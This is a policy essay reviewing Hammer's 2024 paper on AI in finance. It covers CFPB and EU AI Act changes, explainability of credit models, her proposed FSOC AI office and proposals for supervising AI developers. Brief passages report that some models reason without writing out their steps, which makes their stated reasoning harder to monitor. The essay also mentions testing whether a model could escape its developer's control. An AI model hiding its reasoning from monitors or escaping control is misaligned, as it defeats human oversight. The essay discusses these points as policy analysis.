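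The CFPB confirmed in a 2022 circular that lenders must give specific reasons for refusing credit even when they use complex algorithms. It withdrew the circular and 66 other documents on 12 May 2025 in *Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions; Withdrawal* (2025), which describes the withdrawal as "not necessarily final". The National Consumer Law Center, an advocacy group, explained in NCLC (2025) that the statutes, regulations and official interpretations had not changed. The applicant who scored 58 therefore still has a right to specific reasons, but the CFPB is less likely to enforce it, since the agency said at the same time that it was cutting enforcement to what the law strictly requires.

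Comparisons between groups lost more legal support when the CFPB removed the "effects test" from Regulation B, effective 21 July 2026, as the law firm Cooley reported in *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B*. Under this test, also called disparate impact, a lender could break the law without meaning to discriminate if a neutral-looking practice put one group at an unjustified disadvantage. Such a case would start from evidence like the gap between approval rates of 49% and 70%. Lenders can still compare approval rates, but they now have less reason to do so under Regulation B.

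The main entry for banks in the appendix was SR 11-7, the Federal Reserve's 2011 guidance on managing the risk that a model is wrong or that staff misuse it. Hammer described it as covering everything from Excel models to AI. On 17 April 2026 the three federal bank regulators replaced it with the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). The new guidance is narrower: it is aimed mainly at banks with more than $30 billion in assets and excludes simple spreadsheet arithmetic. It also excludes generative AI and agentic AI (systems that carry out tasks on their own) because the regulators consider them "novel and rapidly evolving", so banks have to work out their own controls for those.

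The regulators added that they will not criticise a bank merely for departing from the guidance, though they can still act against unsafe or unsound practices that result from poor model management. The guidance now covers a conventional machine-learning model that forecasts a bank's cash needs, as in Hammer's liquidity example, but not a generative model that does the same job. The conventional model would probably rank near the top of the guidance's scale of importance, because the regulators treat models that manage financial risk as more important than most.

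The EU AI Act is still in force, but Hammer cites it incorrectly. She cites Annex XI "with regard to Article 11" as a requirement for explainability. The European Union's *Annex XI* (2024) belongs to Article 53 and lists the technical documents that providers of general-purpose AI models must keep, which cover matters such as the model's intended tasks, architecture and number of parameters (the values set in training). Article 11 applies to high-risk systems and goes with Annex IV, whose contents match those Hammer describes. Her footnote refers to the European Commission's April 2021 proposal instead of the final Act.

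The error matters because the two annexes apply to different companies. Annex XI applies to the developer of a general-purpose model, and Annex IV to the provider of a high-risk system, which could be a bank that builds its own credit-scoring AI. Neither is designed to tell applicants why they were rejected. The high-risk rules have also been delayed by an amending regulation that took effect on 27 July 2026, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. The rules for uses listed in Annex III, which include assessing people's creditworthiness, will now apply from 2 December 2027, according to *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, a page by the Slovenian regulator AKOS.

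### How much explanation a rule can demand

The loan model above has four inputs, and a lender could produce all three kinds of explanation for it fairly easily. A large language model takes in free text, and none of its billions of numbers stands for debt or time in a job.

Researchers at two leading AI companies have become less ambitious about explaining such models in full. Smith (2025) reported in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that Google DeepMind's team had moved from "ambitious reverse-engineering" to practical problems. Anthropic's team used to aim for a full understanding of neural networks, but Lindsey (2026) wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* on 3 December that it now gives more weight to research that can help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months. A bank that rents a model cannot explain it completely if the developer's own specialists do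 not expect to do so soon.

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, but the text may leave out much of the process that produced the answer, and this problem is getting worse. Lindsey reported that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing down the steps, and that OpenAI had found the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. A lender that copied a model's stated reasons into a rejection letter could not be sure that they were the factors actually considered, which Regulation B requires.

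Tools that look inside a model are improving. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, described one that reads out the concepts a model represents partway through processing. It picked up intermediate steps in the model's reasoning more reliably than earlier versions, but it still had to filter out spurious words, and they asked readers to treat the work as preliminary. An investigator could use such a tool to look for signs that a model had used an applicant's race, but it could not yet provide reasons that a lender would have to defend in court.

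Rules can still require a bank to change one fact in an application and run the language model again, many times if the answers vary. They can also require it to compare results between groups and keep a record of each version of the model. These tests show what changes a decision, but not how the model reached it. Where the law requires specific reasons, a regulator could also require the bank to use the language model only to read the documents, and to produce the score with a simpler model that it can fully explain.

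Most of these checks judge a model by what it does, so for generative AI they are closer to the benchmarks Hammer set aside than to the explanations she put first. Her preference is easier to defend for conventional models, but even for those, US bank regulators rank neither explanations nor benchmarks higher. When evaluating a model's theory is impractical, the Federal Reserve suggests in its guidance "interpretability measures or benchmarking to other models".

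## Who should oversee AI: her proposed office and the Oxford handbook

A bank may have to explain an AI model to several regulators, each with its own rules. Hammer counted six federal agencies with authority over AI in finance, besides state and foreign regulators. In the 2024 paper, she proposed a senior AI function to align US rules. She described the office in only two paragraphs and did not explain how to set it up.

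### What the office would do

The office would mainly harmonise US rules. Suppose a company owns a bank and a brokerage and uses the same chatbot in both. If the bank regulators and the securities regulator define generative AI differently and require different tests, the company needs two compliance systems for one model. The office could try to get the regulators to agree on one definition and accept the same test results.

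The office would also work with foreign regulators and international standard-setters, look for uses of AI that could help the economy grow, and contribute to the FSOC's assessments of systemic risk. Hammer wanted it to have a nonvoting seat on the council for this last task.

Hammer's six agencies leave out two federal regulators that vote on the FSOC, those for credit unions and housing finance. The office would have to include the housing regulator, because it oversees Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, which buy many of the country's home loans, and Hammer rates the use of AI in home loan decisions as high-risk. She also rates its use in insurance underwriting as high-risk, but that would be harder to oversee because a federal office could only try to persuade the state regulators.

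Hammer suggested that the office be led by either the Treasury's chief AI officer or the director of the National Economic Council, which coordinates economic policy in the White House. She was open to other arrangements as long as the office worked with both the Treasury and the council. The choice affects how independent the office would be, because the chief AI officer works for the Treasury Secretary, who chairs the FSOC, and the council's director works for the president. Many of the agencies the office would coordinate are supposed to be independent of both the Treasury Secretary and the president.

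The FSOC has long had this problem. In the Congressional Research Service's *Financial Stability Oversight Council* (2025), Marc Labonte writes that closer coordination may fill gaps between agencies, but may also strengthen the Treasury's control over them and expose regulation to sudden reversals. For example, the council's attention to climate risk has started and stopped under the past three Treasury Secretaries. An AI office could have the same problem.

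Hammer proposed that the office look for innovation because, she wrote, the FSOC is "exclusively focused on risks to financial stability". But the law also requires the council to recommend ways to improve the efficiency and competitiveness of US financial markets. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who chairs the council, announced in December 2025 that it would focus more on growth and on "undue burdens" from strict rules, Reuters reported. Since he already wants to promote innovation, an AI office would probably add more by looking for risks.

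### Who can sit on the FSOC

Only Congress can add a seat. The U.S. Code's *Financial Stability Oversight Council established* lists the members by office:

- The ten voting members are the Treasury Secretary, the heads of eight federal financial regulators and an independent insurance expert whom the president appoints.
- The five nonvoting members are the directors of the Office of Financial Research and the Federal Insurance Office, plus one state regulator each for insurance, banking and securities.

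The council can't get round this by changing its own rules, because under those rules the Act prevails wherever the two conflict (Financial Stability Oversight Council, 2010).

A nonvoting seat is still worth having because it carries a right to attend meetings. According to the Congressional Research Service, a member agency's commissioners, other than its head, can attend only by invitation. But the voting agencies can exclude nonvoting members to protect confidential supervisory information, which includes what examiners learn inside banks. If many banks' liquidity models had the same flaw, this information would reveal it. The agencies could therefore exclude the AI office from the discussion where it could contribute most.

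The work could start without Congress. The council can appoint advisory committees of members, outsiders or both, so it could put an AI official in charge of one. Or the government could give the work to someone who already has a seat. The obvious candidate, though Hammer does not suggest it, is the director of the Office of Financial Research, which collects data and studies systemic risk for the council.

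Hammer wanted the office to be "well-resourced", but the research office was due to have fewer staff in the 2026 fiscal year than at any time since it was first built up. In 2025 the House passed a budget bill that would have eliminated or defunded it, though the final law left that out. Unlike most of the Treasury, the research office and the FSOC have the advantage of not depending on money from Congress, because a charge on large bank holding companies pays for them. The council's budget is small, at $9.3 million for the 2027 fiscal year, according to *Financial Stability Oversight Council Meets on Q3 Monitoring, Household Resilience* (2026).

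The closest existing model for Hammer's proposed AI office is the Federal Insurance Office, the advisory office she oversaw at the Treasury. It deals with foreign counterparts and has a nonvoting seat. Her AI office would work in much the same way, though she doesn't mention the resemblance in the paper. Congress created both the insurance office and its seat.

### What it could change without making rules

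Hammer does not ask for her proposed office to have the power to write rules, and the FSOC has little such power. When it finds a problem in an agency's area, it normally recommends that the agency act. In its first 15 years it used its formal power to do this only once, for money market funds in 2012. It has rarely made formal recommendations to Congress, and Congress has not acted on any of them.

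The head of the AI office would therefore have to persuade the council, which would have to persuade an agency. The Treasury Secretary sets the council's agenda in practice and can block many of its decisions, so the office would achieve little under a secretary who wasn't interested.

The office could do more on technical matters that nobody has a strong reason to oppose. At a roundtable in April 2026, financial firms asked regulators for a common taxonomy for agentic AI, according to the U.S. Treasury (2026). They also wanted industry standards and ways to validate AI that passes through several suppliers before it reaches a bank. Even without legal powers, the office could draft a taxonomy for agencies to adopt in their own guidance.

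Cases with no rule to harmonise are harder. The federal bank regulators' 2026 guidance on models excludes generative and agentic AI, as the previous section explained. An AI office could tell all three agencies that they had left the same gap and propose text to fill it, but the agencies would have to issue it. State attorneys general have taken the matter to Congress instead. Pape (2026) reports in *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system* that they want Congress to move in the opposite direction from the federal agencies.

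### What exists in late 2026

Parts of the office Hammer proposed now exist, but in separate places and without the seat she proposed. The Treasury has an AI Transformation Office and a chief AI officer, Paras Malik. Malik's September 2025 strategy, *U.S. Department of the Treasury's AI Strategy for OMB Memorandum M-25-21*, covers the Treasury's own use of AI. In 2026 his office extended its work to the financial industry. Between March and May, it and the FSOC's staff held four roundtables for financial firms, technology companies and regulators, described in U.S. Treasury's *Treasury Concludes the Artificial Intelligence Innovation Series* (2026). Participants asked for clearer and more consistent rules, which supports Hammer's view that fragmentation is a problem for firms.

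The FSOC has had an AI working group since December 2025. According to PYMNTS's *Financial Stability Council Trains Its Lens on Cyberattacks and AI*, the group was set up to identify useful applications of AI for the agencies and to encourage public-private dialogue about responsible adoption. Bessent has said that the council is working with international counterparts on AI, according to the U.S. Treasury. These activities cover much of Hammer's list.

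The Treasury, however, put more emphasis on innovation than Hammer did. It said the roundtables would inform policy recommendations "to address barriers to innovation". Christina Skinner, the Treasury official responsible for the FSOC, argued that old rules can make firms reluctant to innovate and that this reluctance can threaten financial stability. Hammer also wanted her office to promote innovation, but alongside harmonised rules and protection from harm.

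The council discussed the working group's progress on 15 July 2026. U.S. Treasury's *Readout* (2026) lists no AI official among the members present. Malik could have attended as staff, but he is not entitled to a seat.

President Trump has also said he will appoint an AI adviser. He announced on 25 September that the adviser would not be Bessent, and gave no details of how the role would work, according to The Straits Times' *Trump says Treasury’s Scott Bessent will not be his AI czar* (2026). The appointment will not fill the gap Hammer identified unless the adviser gets a specific mandate for finance.

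Britain has appointed two "AI Champions" for financial services, Harriet Rees of Starling Bank and Rohit Dhawan of Lloyds Banking Group. In November the government extended their appointments into 2027, according to Business Quarter's *Treasury extends financial services AI initiative* (2026). They coordinate a plan to increase the industry's use of AI. Both are executives at banks the plan affects, whereas Hammer proposed a public office that would also look for gaps in regulation.

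### Overseeing banks and overseeing AI companies

Hammer's office would deal with how financial firms use AI and would not supervise the companies that build it. She wrote in the paper that regulating foundation models, the large general-purpose models that other products are built on, "doesn't directly fall within financial regulation", and that AI-specific regulators might handle some problems better. Several proposals in 2026 borrowed from finance, but they do not all address the same companies.

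Patrick Harker was president of the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia from 2015 to 2025 and now teaches at Wharton. In *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI* (2026), he argued that examiners already have tools to make sure banks' AI systems operate safely, even though recent federal guidance did not set rules. His approach is quicker than Hammer's plan because examiners can already enter a bank and demand changes. But it doesn't solve the problem she raises, since examiners at different agencies may use the same tools differently.

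In September 2026, the umbrella group for state bank regulators published a voluntary playbook of questions, documents and risk tiers for examiners inspecting a bank's AI. State agencies supervise about 79% of US banks, according to Pape (2026), in *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI*. The playbook gives examiners in different states a common starting point, and the states wrote it without a new federal office.

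Examiners also need to be able to act on what they find. Federal regulators recently made it harder for their staff to issue and escalate criticism of banks. The top Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee asked the regulators to scrap those policies because they could obstruct oversight of AI risks, according to Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks*. The outcome of this dispute matters more for Harker's approach than for Hammer's, because he relies on the examiners.

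Peter Conti-Brown, another Wharton professor, proposed bank-style supervision and stress tests for AI companies in Knowledge at Wharton's *Should AI Companies Be Supervised Like Banks?* (2026), to manage the risks of increasingly powerful developers. In a bank stress test, the regulator estimates whether each bank's capital would stay above a minimum in a severe recession. Nobody has an equivalent single measure of the chance that a model will help a criminal or escape its developer's control, so a stress test for an AI company would have to consist of separate trials, such as an attempt to steal the model.

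*Dedicated continuous supervision of AI companies*, a post on the forum LessWrong, makes a related case for supervisors who watch AI developers all the time. It treats finance as a more useful comparison than nuclear power, although a nuclear accident looks more like the catastrophes people fear from AI. The post considers the main weakness of such supervision, regulatory capture, in which officials start to serve the companies they oversee.

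Others would give the job to a private body. Thomas (2026), in *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI*, supports a self-regulatory organisation under federal supervision, modelled on FINRA, which licenses US stockbrokers. He first proposed it in April, and Google adopted the structure in its own plan in June. Thomas also lists Bessent and Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, as supporters. Hammer and Brett Hemenway Falk used the same model in 2023 for digital asset developers, but Hammer's 2024 paper does not apply it to AI developers.

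FINRA oversees thousands of brokerage firms, so no single firm can easily control it. Only a few companies build the most powerful AI models, and each would have far more influence over a self-regulatory body that they funded and advised. Such a body could hire experts and update its standards faster than a government agency can. But it would need a public regulator with the staff to check its work and the power to overrule it, so the government would still have to build much of the expertise that self-regulation was supposed to save it from building.

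The same AI risk can involve both banks and developers. On 7 April 2026, Bessent and the Federal Reserve's chair, Jerome Powell, called in the chief executives of five systemically important banks to brief them on Claude Mythos Preview, according to Notice & Comment's *A Procedural Framework for Frontier-AI Cyber Risk Convenings*. Anthropic had decided not to release the model to the public after finding that it could discover hidden software flaws faster than any existing tool. Bank regulators can require a bank to fix its software, but they do not supervise Anthropic.

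Hammer's office could be useful in such a case. The FSOC can designate only financial firms for stricter regulation, which rules out an ordinary AI developer, but the law also requires it to identify threats that arise outside the financial services marketplace. A specialist with a seat on the council could explain what a new model might do to banks, and the council could ask Congress to act if no agency had the authority. Another regulator would still have to decide whether the developer had taken enough care.

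### Her roles in AI law

Hammer also belongs to several expert groups. RegHorizon lists her as co-chair of the International Expert Consortium on AI, which her paper calls by its full name, the International Expert Consortium on the Regulation, Economics, and Computer Science of AI (RECSAI). The consortium met at the AI for Good summit in Geneva on 30 May 2024, where the law professor Jeremias Adams-Prassl gave a presentation. Hammer cites his argument that regulating a new technology too quickly can have unintended consequences and hold back useful innovation.

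She is an elected member of the American Law Institute, an organisation of judges, lawyers and law professors that writes summaries of the law and recommendations for improving it. Courts often follow them but don't have to. One of its projects is on civil liability for AI, meaning who must pay when an AI system causes harm. The question also needs an answer in finance. At the Treasury's last roundtable in May, participants asked regulators to start discussing liability, particularly for AI agents that buy things on a customer's behalf (U.S. Treasury, 2026).

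Point Zero Forum's *Featured speakers* lists another position for her, co-chair of the Bretton Woods Committee's working group on AI. That biography is out of date in other respects, and RegHorizon's newer one mentions only that she is a member of the committee. She may have left the post, or RegHorizon may have omitted it. None of these groups can make binding rules, so her positions give her a say in the debate over AI law but no authority over companies.

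### The Oxford handbook

Her largest project in AI law is *The Oxford Handbook of the Foundations and Regulation of Generative AI*, which she edited with Philipp Hacker, Andreas Engel and Brent Mittelstadt. It covers how the technology works, how governments regulate it and what it may do to society. Hammer wrote the 2024 paper for this book. She does not necessarily share the views in other contributors' chapters.

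She did co-write the introduction with the other three editors. The four explain how generative AI differs from earlier AI, describe its uses in text, images, music and science, and ask whether it is a lasting change or temporary hype. They compare new laws such as the EU AI Act with older ones on data protection, privacy and copyright. They conclude that for now the "Old Guard" regulates generative AI "more tightly and effectively than the 'Newcomers'", but that this may change once the new laws are fully in force.

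Older laws have an advantage because authorities and courts already know how to apply them. They also don't depend on a particular technology. A person in the EU who is rejected by a bank's fully automated decision can already rely on the General Data Protection Regulation, which has restricted such decisions since 2018. The AI Act's requirements for credit-scoring systems have been delayed until December 2027. The editors' conclusion therefore still holds for credit decisions, mainly because the new rules don't apply yet.

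It is less secure for the companies that build general-purpose models. The AI Act's obligations for them began to apply in August 2025, so authorities can now use both old and new law against the same developer. Data protection law covers what a developer does with personal data, and copyright law covers protected works, but neither was written for a model that helps someone carry out a cyberattack. The AI Act makes developers of the most powerful models assess and reduce such risks. The "Newcomers" may prove more effective against those risks, even if the older laws continue to produce more cases.

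The balance can also change when older laws lose force and no new AI law replaces them, as has happened with the US rollbacks since Hammer wrote her appendix.
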